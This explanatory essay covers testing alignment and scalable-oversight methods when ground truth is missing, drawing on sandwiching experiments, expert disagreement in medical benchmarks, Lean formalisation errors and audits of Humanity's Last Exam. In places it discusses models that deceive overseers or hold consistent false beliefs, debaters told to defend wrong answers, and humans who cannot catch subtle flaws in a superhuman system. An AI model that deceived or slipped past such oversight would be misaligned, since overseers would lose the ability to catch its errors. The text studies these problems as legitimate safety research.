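# Evaluating alignment methods without ground truth, and how far expert judgement can be trusted

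## What ground truth is and why testing an alignment method needs it

An alignment method is a training or oversight procedure meant to make an AI model do what its developers or users intend. To test one, researchers apply it to a model and count how often the model then behaves well. This requires someone who can tell good behaviour from bad. Almost anyone can do so on easy tasks, but for medical advice, legal analysis or scientific research, researchers usually rely on human experts, who disagree with one another and are sometimes all wrong.

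Suppose a clinic must choose between two AI advisers. To train adviser A, the developer asked doctors to rate its answers and reinforced the ones they rated highly. Adviser B was trained the same way, except that the doctors read a second model's criticism of each answer before rating it. The clinic wants the one that gives sounder advice, so it asks its own doctors to grade both on a few hundred old cases. The doctors disagree about which is better.

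Such splits are common. HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating medical AI in which physicians judge whether a model's answer meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases, though most cases had only two or three graders. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones, and the clinic should expect the same of two competent advisers. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) compared several language models with a panel of physicians on 360 medical dialogues and found that the physicians often differed more from each other than the AI differed from them. This doesn't show whether the AI was right, since it could agree with a panel that is mistaken.

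*Ground truth* is whether an answer or action is in fact right, for example whether this drug will harm this patient. An *answer key* is the recorded set of answers used to score a model, and it may differ from the ground truth. A *rater* is a person or model that grades outputs, and an expert rater is one with training in the field. An *oversight method* is an alignment method that helps a weaker judge supervise a stronger model. The procedure behind adviser B is an oversight method that does this by supplying criticism.

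Machine-learning practitioners often treat the first two terms as the same and call the answer key "the ground truth". Some authors think an answer key is nearly all we can get. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, in *Position*, argue that people and their instruments construct every ground truth dataset, and that none is a neutral measurement. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives the example of diagnosing multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis requires that at least 10% of the cells in the bone marrow be clonal plasma cells, but two experienced haematologists can classify the same borderline cell differently. Gitau thinks neither is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. A model that scores 94% against their labels agrees with a particular consensus 94% of the time, which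 doesn't mean it matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

The distinction holds even though the point about labels is sound. The clinic needs its adviser to be right about whether the patient will deteriorate without chemotherapy. That isn't a matter of convention, although the name for a borderline cell may partly be.

### The two jobs that experts do

Experts usually supply both the ratings or labels used for training and the answers used as the standard for testing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes this as normal in development, with the data used to train an algorithm also becoming the standard for measuring its accuracy.

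A test cannot detect an error that appears in both the adviser's answers and the doctors' answer key. Suppose the clinic's test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the doctors answer 15 of them wrong because of a habit they all picked up in medical school. Adviser A has learned to answer exactly as the doctors do. Adviser B has learned to answer most of those 15 correctly, but gets two of the others wrong.

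| | Right where the doctors are right (85) | Right where the doctors are wrong (15) | Score against the doctors' key | Answers in fact right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 85 | 0 | 100 | 85 |
| Adviser B | 83 | 12 | 86 | 95 |

B scores 86 because it matches the key on 83 questions plus the three where it repeats the doctors' mistake. The clinic would buy A and couldn't tell from the scores that this was the wrong choice. A new panel of doctors with the same schooling would confirm it. Using different people for training and testing helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

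*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how managers at a major US hospital evaluated five AI tools for purchase. Each tool had high reported accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts. The managers confronted how uncertain those labels were only when they tried the tools in practice and looked for explanations. Experts at work deal with this uncertainty through practices that the labels don't capture.

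### Random error, systematic error and what agreement is worth

The doctors' shared habit is a systematic error: it pushes judgements the same way every time. Random error varies from one judgement to the next and has no direction. A simple model shows why the difference matters. Let an answer have true merit $t$, and let rater $i$ give it the score

$$x_i = t + b + e_i,$$

where $b$ is an error that all the raters share and $e_i$ is the rater's own error, independent of the others', with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ raters then has an expected squared error of

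$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $\sigma = 2$ and $b = 1$ on a ten-point scale, one rater's expected squared error is 5. Averaging sixteen raters reduces it to 1.25, and adding more raters can't reduce it below 1.

Judgements are reliable if they repeat or agree, and valid if they are correct. Hiring more raters improves reliability, but it improves validity only up to the limit that $b$ sets. A perfectly reliable measure can still be invalid. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites work by Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that relied on patients' health costs to allocate health resources. Adding up a patient's bills twice gives the same total, but spending is a poor proxy for need, and using it can put Black patients at a disadvantage.

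Studies of disagreement can measure only the errors that raters do not share, so Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis of HealthBench grades would not detect a mistake common to all 186 physicians. They attribute 2.4% of the variance to level noise, meaning that some physicians are stricter than others across the board, and 15.8% to the criterion. They link the remaining 81.8% to pattern noise, meaning that physicians react differently to particular cases, and to chance variation in each physician's own grading. That remainder must also contain real differences in quality between answers, since their model has no separate term for the case. When they dropped the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

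Random errors in the key do less damage. If the key is right with probability $q$ on a yes-or-no question, and an adviser is right with probability $a$, independently of the key's errors, then the adviser's expected score is $aq + (1-a)(1-q)$. The expected gap between two advisers' scores is therefore the gap in their accuracy multiplied by $2q - 1$. Advisers who are right 90% and 70% of the time score 82% and 66% against a key with $q = 0.9$, and 58% and 54% against one with $q = 0.6$. The better adviser still leads on average, but on 300 questions luck could easily erase a four-point lead.

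*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this flattening in chest X-rays. Five radiologists set the answer key for 500 images by majority vote, and three other radiologists took the test alongside AI models. The study scored answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed findings and false alarms. At spotting support devices, the three radiologists scored 0.98 on images where the five had agreed almost completely, more than 0.22 ahead of the models Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1. Where the five had split three to two, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models scored slightly higher, at about 0.76. A test that pools the two kinds of image hides most of the models' weakness. Since the key is a majority vote, the radiologists' lower score on contested images may only mean that they sided with the minority.

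### Who can know the answer

How much all this matters depends on who is in a position to know the truth, and when.

Anyone can easily check some answers. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the result is quick. Anyone can also read a drug's label to see whether an adviser's recommended dose exceeds the maximum.

On other questions, only experts can tell which answer is right. A radiologist, for example, can often tell whether a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia when a layperson cannot. Researchers use this gap in sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts score the result. The scores are only as reliable as the experts' answers, and expert-written answer keys do contain errors.

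Some questions that experts cannot settle become answerable with time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A clinic can follow its patients for a year to see whose prognosis was correct. An evaluator can avoid the wait by giving a model a research problem whose solution is now known but appeared after the model's training data ends.

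For some questions, nobody can tell which answer is right. If a patient takes the recommended drug and recovers, no one can observe whether she would have recovered without it. A trial can estimate the drug's average effect over many patients, but not its effect on her. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar problem in AI safety. A person who can read a transcript of a model's behaviour and judge it has ground truth, and can fix what is wrong. But someone overseeing a system smarter than themselves has "no way of obtaining ground truth", because the system's actions may be too complex to follow and the flaws in them too subtle to catch.

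### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the ones people misjudge

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, following a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks have clear evaluation criteria, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Examples are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

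A fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria, can still be easy to supervise. People would struggle to define what makes something look like a bus, but they recognise buses easily, so they can supervise a model that labels pictures of them. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. In the equation above, $b$ is then large and nobody knows its size. A bigger panel won't reduce $b$, and the panel's agreement may be misleading.

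They think alignment research is full of such tasks, and their argument about handing that research to AI rests on this claim. Researchers most need to know whether a deployed model will take a harmful action, but they cannot safely put a powerful model where it could do serious damage and wait to see. So they measure proxies for alignment, such as performance on honesty tests, and then judge how strongly a good result suggests that the model will avoid harmful actions once deployed. Physicists were able to correct their mistake about the aether because later experiments revealed it without doing much harm. If researchers are overconfident that a model is safe, they might discover their mistake only when the model causes harm.

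A single task can also have both crisp and fuzzy parts. Automated red teaming, in which one model searches for bad behaviour in another, ends in a crisp count, but a person or model first has to make fuzzy decisions about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics is the field where answers can be checked with the least reliance on expert judgement. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its core, the kernel, checks every step. Apart from rare software bugs, a proof that passes establishes its formal statement. Nobody needs to know the answer beforehand, so a test can use unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026,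 on which a model scores by producing a Lean proof or disproof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of them in the benchmark run and five over all attempts.

It did need 68 correct problem statements. AI had formalized 18 of them, and at launch Epoch AI was still seeking further expert review of those. The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the intended one, because it has no access to what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example: for all natural numbers $a, b, c, n$ with $n \geq 3$, $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample.

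That slip is fairly harmless because it makes the statement false, so no proof of it can pass. A slip that makes the statement trivially true is worse. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the textbook theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, meaning there is a point $x$ such that $f(y) \leq f(x)$ for every $y$. Reversing the quantifiers gives the statement that for every $y$ there is some $x$ with $f(y) \leq f(x)$, which is trivial because $x$ can be $y$ itself. The kernel will accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader will credit the model with proving the original theorem.

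Benchmarks contain errors of both kinds. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases software could certify the defect, for instance by finding a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other. Many variants overlap, so these counts are not an error rate. Tests on corrected subsets showed that the defects could raise or lower a model's score.

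The same gap appears in new research. Of the roughly 290 results with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. Long statements are also hard to check. The company Axiom Math has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement rests on some 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them, and regards the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable evidence, since a garbled statement of such an intricate theorem would probably be false and therefore unprovable. It is weaker protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

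Models can take over some of this reading. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects and asked six models whether each one matched its informal source. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time, while answering "no match" every time would have scored 56%. To score the models, they needed an answer key. GPT-6 Astra proposed the labels, and a human annotator decided the cases in which Astra was unsure. A mistake that Astra made with confidence could therefore have stayed in the key, and a model that made the same mistake would have been marked correct.

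## Sandwiching: non-experts supervise, experts score

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but no comparable tool exists for medical advice, so people have to supervise models that often know more than they do. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching as a way to practise this while experts can still catch the mistakes. It is called sandwiching because the model knows more about the task than the non-experts who supervise it and less than the experts who score the result.

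### Cotra's proposal and the two loops

Cotra's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had learned enough about illnesses and remedies that it could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. By default it didn't, because it was trained to continue text as internet users would write it. Developers often correct this by having people rate the model's answers, but raters who know less than the model may reward bad advice that sounds good.

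Suppose the clinic asks its receptionists to supervise the medical adviser. They may question it, retrain it, divide a problem among themselves or have a second model explain the technical terms, but they may not consult a doctor or a medical textbook. Once the receptionists are satisfied, the doctors grade the adviser. Cotra's own examples include people who cannot program supervising a coding model, and people who barely know French supervising a model that translates between French and English.

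Sandwiching could be very hard, since people already face a version of the problem without AI. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but together they will probably draft a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer would.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into a research programme on *scalable oversight*, which is supervision that keeps working once models match or exceed human abilities. In the programme's inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly try to align the model until they are convinced that it behaves well. The experts then compare it with a model that they have carefully supervised themselves. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and rerun the inner loop. They finish by judging whether any method of that type is good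 enough, how often it fails and how harmful the failures would be.

The goal is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, with no feedback from the outer loop. If a model surpasses every expert, nobody will be able to grade the attempt and send the supervisors back to try again.

This is why experts must stay out of the inner loop. If a doctor labels a few dozen answers for the receptionists, the receptionists' success may be due to the doctor's knowledge, and supervisors of a superhuman model would have no such expert to help them. Cotra agreed with a critic that data from experts must be excluded along with the experts themselves. Expert knowledge can also leak in through the outer loop. If researchers try fifty versions of a method and keep the one the doctors scored highest, they have used the doctors' judgement fifty times to select it.

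Some researchers define sandwiching more broadly, as any test that withholds the ground truth or some other form of validation. Participants with limited resources, such as access only to non-experts, do whatever they can to get good results, and the researchers then score those results against what they withheld. Under this definition, the clinic could replace its doctors' grades with records of how the patients fared a year later. The broader definition is useful because researchers don't have to rely on expert judgement where better evidence exists. Both definitions require that the supervisors never see the answers.

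### From a good score to a trustworthy method

Suppose the doctors grade the receptionists' adviser as highly as one they supervised themselves. The conclusion that the receptionists' method could be trusted with a superhuman model rests on four premises:

1. The experts' scores are right.
2. The model knows more about the task than the non-experts do.
3. The method uses no expert input.
4. A method that succeeds here will also succeed on models that surpass the experts.

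Expert scores are sometimes wrong, as in the clinic's comparison of advisers A and B. On moral questions, experts may also have no agreed standard to apply. If laypeople and ethicists disagree about how much of one's income to give to charity, the laypeople may train a model to reflect their own view without making an error. A sandwiching experiment would count this as failed supervision. The design therefore suits medicine or law better than questions of value.

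The difference in knowledge between the model and the non-experts is hard to get right. If the model lacks the medical knowledge, the receptionists will fail however good their method is. If it already answers well when asked, they can succeed by copying it. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. They call a capable model misaligned if it does badly when simply asked. The non-experts must also lack the relevant knowledge, or they can answer correctly without supervising the model.

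Even if no expert takes part, the model may have learned from experts during training. Bowman and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions are fairly common on the web, so their model had to some extent already received supervised training for the task. The non-experts may then be benefiting from exam answers that experts wrote years before. The model would not have had this preparation for a new kind of task.

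Sandwiching experiments need experts to do the scoring, so they cannot test whether a method that succeeds would also work on models beyond expert level. A doctor's reasoning may also be easier to explain to a layperson than a superhuman model's reasoning would be to a doctor. Failures are more informative than successes, because there is little reason to trust a method with a better model if it cannot help laypeople catch the mistakes of a mediocre one.

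### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues also ran a first experiment, which simplified sandwiching in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The experiment therefore tested whether people could get right answers out of an unreliable model through conversation.

The study used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU is a benchmark drawn largely from practice exams at school, university and professional level. QuALITY contains questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes per question, which made them non-experts on a text they could otherwise have understood. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from Anthropic, where most of the authors worked.

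Five people worked on each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The researchers dropped one person from each group because those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, far above the others and above the model. Someone who outperforms the model isn't a non-expert in the sense the design requires, but dropping these two left four people per task and removed the participants the model was least likely to help.

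| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Participants using the model scored about ten points above the model's best result on both tasks, but well below the expert estimates. On MMLU, participants said they asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, distrusted the model's arithmetic, and asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation between questions. On QuALITY, they said they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

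They also became overconfident. With the model, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, but their accuracy was 75%. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, but was right on 81% of them. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to produce justified confidence.

The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Real supervisors of a superhuman model would not have this feedback. The feedback may not have helped much, since accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was too weak for high-stakes use and that their results did not show it would work on more capable systems.

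### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

The pairs' success has a less encouraging explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, obtained the transcripts and counted the messages people sent to the model. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter version for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, adds that accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

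They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Doing so would score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if no one judged the model's reasoning.

A rough calculation shows how far such a strategy could go. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses among four options on the others. Her accuracy alone is

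$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

For this to equal 57.2%, $k$ must be about 0.43. If she defers whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right on a share $m$ of those questions, the pair's accuracy is

$$k + (1-k)m.$$

With $m = 0.572$, the model's accuracy when asked directly, this gives 75.6%. The pairs in the experiment scored 75.4%. The two figures are this close partly by luck, because people often have partial knowledge and the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. But the match shows that pairs could reach the MMLU result without any skill at oversight.

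If the model is equally accurate on the questions she knows, the pair's advantage over the model alone is $k(1-m)$. This is 18 points in this example, but only 2 points for a model that is right 95% of the time. If the model knows everything she knows, the advantage is zero. The strategy stops helping as models improve, which is when oversight matters most.

The message counts don't prove that people behaved this way. Hard questions may lead to both longer conversations and wrong answers, so questioning the model could have helped even though longer conversations more often ended in wrong answers. On QuALITY, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Participants hadn't read the whole story, so they knew few answers in advance, and they could check a quotation by searching the text. The QuALITY result is better evidence that people were checking the model's claims, though the checking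 was unusually easy.

### Two experiments with little knowledge to contribute

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on topics participants would know little about. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They could talk freely with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. When asked directly, the model answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and passed on the tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful.

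The participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its direct answer. The difference was statistically significant.

In the study, the model was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, and participants got 72 of these right. But to finish at 71% overall, they must have missed about 100 of the 576 questions the model got right, so they lost more by doubting its correct answers than they gained by correcting its mistakes.

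In 20 of the 72 successes, the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation, having given the wrong one when the researchers asked it beforehand, so participants didn't have to catch it in an error. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is good at deceiving or whose false beliefs are consistent.

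Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. An unplanned analysis found that the arguments helped on questions where the model was wrong. But participants who read them trusted the model less, although it was usually right, and gave less accurate probabilities overall.

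The second study gave people more time and better resources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, most of whom had no professional experience in law or medicine, and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions. Participants estimated how likely each option was, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and updated their estimates. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants again knew that it was right most of the time.

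The guidance did not help. Participants with it scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the guidance did slightly but significantly worse. That difference disappeared in a second wave of 39, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer and worked under somewhat different instructions. Part of the problem was the quality of the guidance. Recchia and colleagues had experts review it for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and the experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

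More worryingly, the research made people surer of GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. This happened in both groups, and also in the second wave, where mistakes cost money. Confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research was somewhat informative.

Two biases could have influenced participants. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the broader tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants' written explanations fit both. Several found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

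Even careful people can become confident in a wrong answer. A legal answer, for example, may cite five real rules and misapply a sixth. Someone who checks it claim by claim will find support for most of it, and may grow more confident with each check without ever finding the mistake.

Finding no errors is a good reason to trust an answer more if the search would probably have turned one up. But the participants overrated what 20 minutes of searching in an unfamiliar field could reveal. The experiment also cannot separate confirmation bias from the difficulty of the questions, because it did not randomly assign anyone to do the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer.

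A separate group of ten people worked without AI and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among people who saw GPT-4's answer without the guidance. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This is weak evidence because the group was small and not randomly assigned, but it is what one would expect if seeing the answer pulled both good and bad researchers towards the model's own score of 75%.

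These results don't show that scalable oversight fails in general. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested two simple methods on two-option questions with lay judges, and that expert judges or a debate over several rounds might do better.

### Why deference is the baseline to beat

An oversight method should do better than no oversight, which at its simplest means accepting whatever the model answers. Many experiments set an easier target. Researchers testing debate often compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues to the judge for an answer they have assigned. They assign the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. A method can then beat consultancy just by making judges less trusting.

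In *open consultancy*, the model gives the answer it favours and explains why. This is closer to use outside the laboratory, where nobody tells the model to argue for a wrong answer half the time. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it also scores 75%, so an oversight method that scores 71% makes the final answers worse. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend open consultancy as a baseline. When they published, they knew of no public test in which human judges overseeing a frontier model had used an oversight method to beat this baseline. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there was still no documented case of a frontier AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

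Accuracy alone can make deference look better than it is. A *false acceptance* is a rater's approval of a wrong output, and a judge who always defers accepts every wrong output. The participants in the first study avoided 72 of 192 possible false acceptances, but they also raised about 100 false alarms by rejecting correct answers. If rejecting an answer only meant asking a doctor for a second opinion, their judgement would be better than blind deference as long as a false acceptance did at least one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. For a dangerous drug dose, it does far more harm than that. Researchers should therefore report results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

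Judges can also defer to a model without seeing its answer. Suppose a company asks its staff to determine whether a new model is aligned. They can guess what the model would claim about itself, they have seen it perform well at other tasks, and their employer would welcome a positive result. They may believe the claim before they apply any oversight method. To test whether a method still works when judges are already inclined to believe the model, Recchia and colleagues suggest deliberately showing them its answer first.

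### Models in place of people

Experiments with human participants often take weeks to set up. In *artificial sandwiching*, a weaker model takes the non-expert's place, so researchers can try a new method in hours. For example, a small model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can read only a few pages at a time might question another that has read the whole document.

Replacing the non-expert with a model brings back the problem of deference. A small and a large version of the same assistant may differ only in ability. If their goals are the same, the small one should copy the large one's answer. Researchers must therefore add misbehaviour for the small model to oversee, for instance by telling one debater to defend a wrong answer. The test then covers only the misbehaviour they thought to add, and it gives them no practice working with people.

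A stronger model standing in for a non-expert may also succeed because it already knows more of the answers. Recchia and colleagues discuss work by Engels and colleagues in which more capable models were better judges of debates, but the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so this could explain the improvement. Some findings from model judges do match those from people. Kenton and colleagues used weak models as judges and found that debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy in overall accuracy, but helped when the supervised model was wrong. Participants in the first human study showed the same pattern when they read arguments for both sides.

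Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, put models in all three roles. The task was to write a requirements document, which sets out what a finished website should do. The user has a site in mind but can't describe it in professional terms. The method breaks the job into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose between options, rank them, or reply "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses each answer to shape later questions.

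For the main test, language models wrote 37 target documents based on real websites. A model that had access to the target played the user, and another model counted how many of the target's requirements the finished document met. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the finished documents, the share of requirements met rose from 0.359 after ordinary conversation to 0.554 with the new method, a relative improvement of 54%.

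Much of that gain comes from a poor baseline. Gemini's own coding tool scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, so ordinary conversation had lowered the score. Compared with the tool, the new method improved the score by 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 the corresponding scores were 0.618 and 0.597, a much smaller difference. The simulated user also had a complete description of the desired result, which a real customer may not have. The researchers tried the method with one human non-expert on ten cases, and the scores rose as the conversation went on.

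The experiment also tests something narrower than Cotra had in mind. The user decides which features the site should have, so the main difficulty is eliciting those preferences. A receptionist supervising medical advice has to judge facts she doesn't know, and asking her what she wants won't reveal the correct dose. Better questions can help a model understand what someone wants, but that person may still be unable to tell whether the model has delivered it.

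Zhou and colleagues then trained the model that asks the questions. When they penalised it only for questions that drew a "don't care", its average score rose from 0.527 to 0.536. This training used only feedback from the simulated non-expert, as sandwiching requires. Adding a reward from an evaluator that compared the results with the target document produced a larger gain, to 0.559, but it gave the training process access to the answers.

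## How often expert-written answers turn out to be wrong

A sandwiching experiment ends by comparing its results with expert judgement. Researchers often skip new expert grading and treat a benchmark's existing answers as correct, as Bowman and colleagues did with MMLU. Since 2025, several groups have checked the answer keys of difficult benchmarks. The share of questions they found to have a fault ranges from under a fifth to more than half.

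Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, audited six physics benchmarks and found several reasons why correct answers were marked wrong. Sometimes the key is wrong. One question asks for the ratio of two non-negative quantities, but the key gives $-\sqrt{2}$. Whoever wrote the question derived the right expression but made an arithmetic error in the last line, which should have given $2-\sqrt{2}$. Sometimes the question has no single answer. Another problem asks for an energy without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Sometimes the question and the key are both fine, but the marking software fails to recognise that $\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}$ and $\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$ are equal.

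Ansari and colleagues use *benchmark error* for a wrong answer key or a defective question, and *grader error* for a failure to recognise a right answer. A *model error* is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct key, and this is what a test score should reflect. Most audits count wrong keys and defective questions together, so a 30% error rate doesn't mean that experts answered 30% of the questions wrongly.

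### The making of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, meant to test AI models at the limit of expert knowledge. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 people wrote questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

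Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on several leading models. It went forward only if the models failed or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 attempts. Each received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees, who graded it against a rubric and suggested improvements. The final set was chosen in a second round.

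The reviewers did not have to fully verify an author's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is enough to see whether a question is clear, but rarely enough to check the answer to a graduate-level problem. An author could therefore earn money and a publication for a question that no one else had solved.

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the company checked the 321 text-only questions using a literature-searching agent and independent experts. The literature supported about half of the official answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted the rest, which FutureHouse put at 29%, give or take 3.7 points. FutureHouse responded by releasing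 a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

One disputed question, which could matter in a clinic, is about how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour, so a model that gave the safer answer, immediate use, would lose a point. FutureHouse read the American standard as allowing an hour for vials but not for ampoules, and an independent expert agreed that staff should use an ampoule immediately.

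The organisers then ran their own check. The revised preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports expert disagreement of about 18% on a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule closer to the one FutureHouse used. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting an error, although the two sets of questions also differed.

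The organisers described their figure as normal for a demanding benchmark and pointed out that physicians often disagree about complex cases. The HealthBench grades did show such disagreement, but this is a weak defence because the rules required contributors to write questions with unambiguous answers that experts in the field accept. If experts disagree about a fifth of the questions, those questions break the rule, whichever expert is right.

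*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each problem, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times as a test of whether the answer could be reproduced. An internal team made the final decision and passed a question only if it found nothing wrong with the problem or the answer. Two expert teams independently worked on corrections to questions that looked repairable, and the internal team chose between their versions or combined them.

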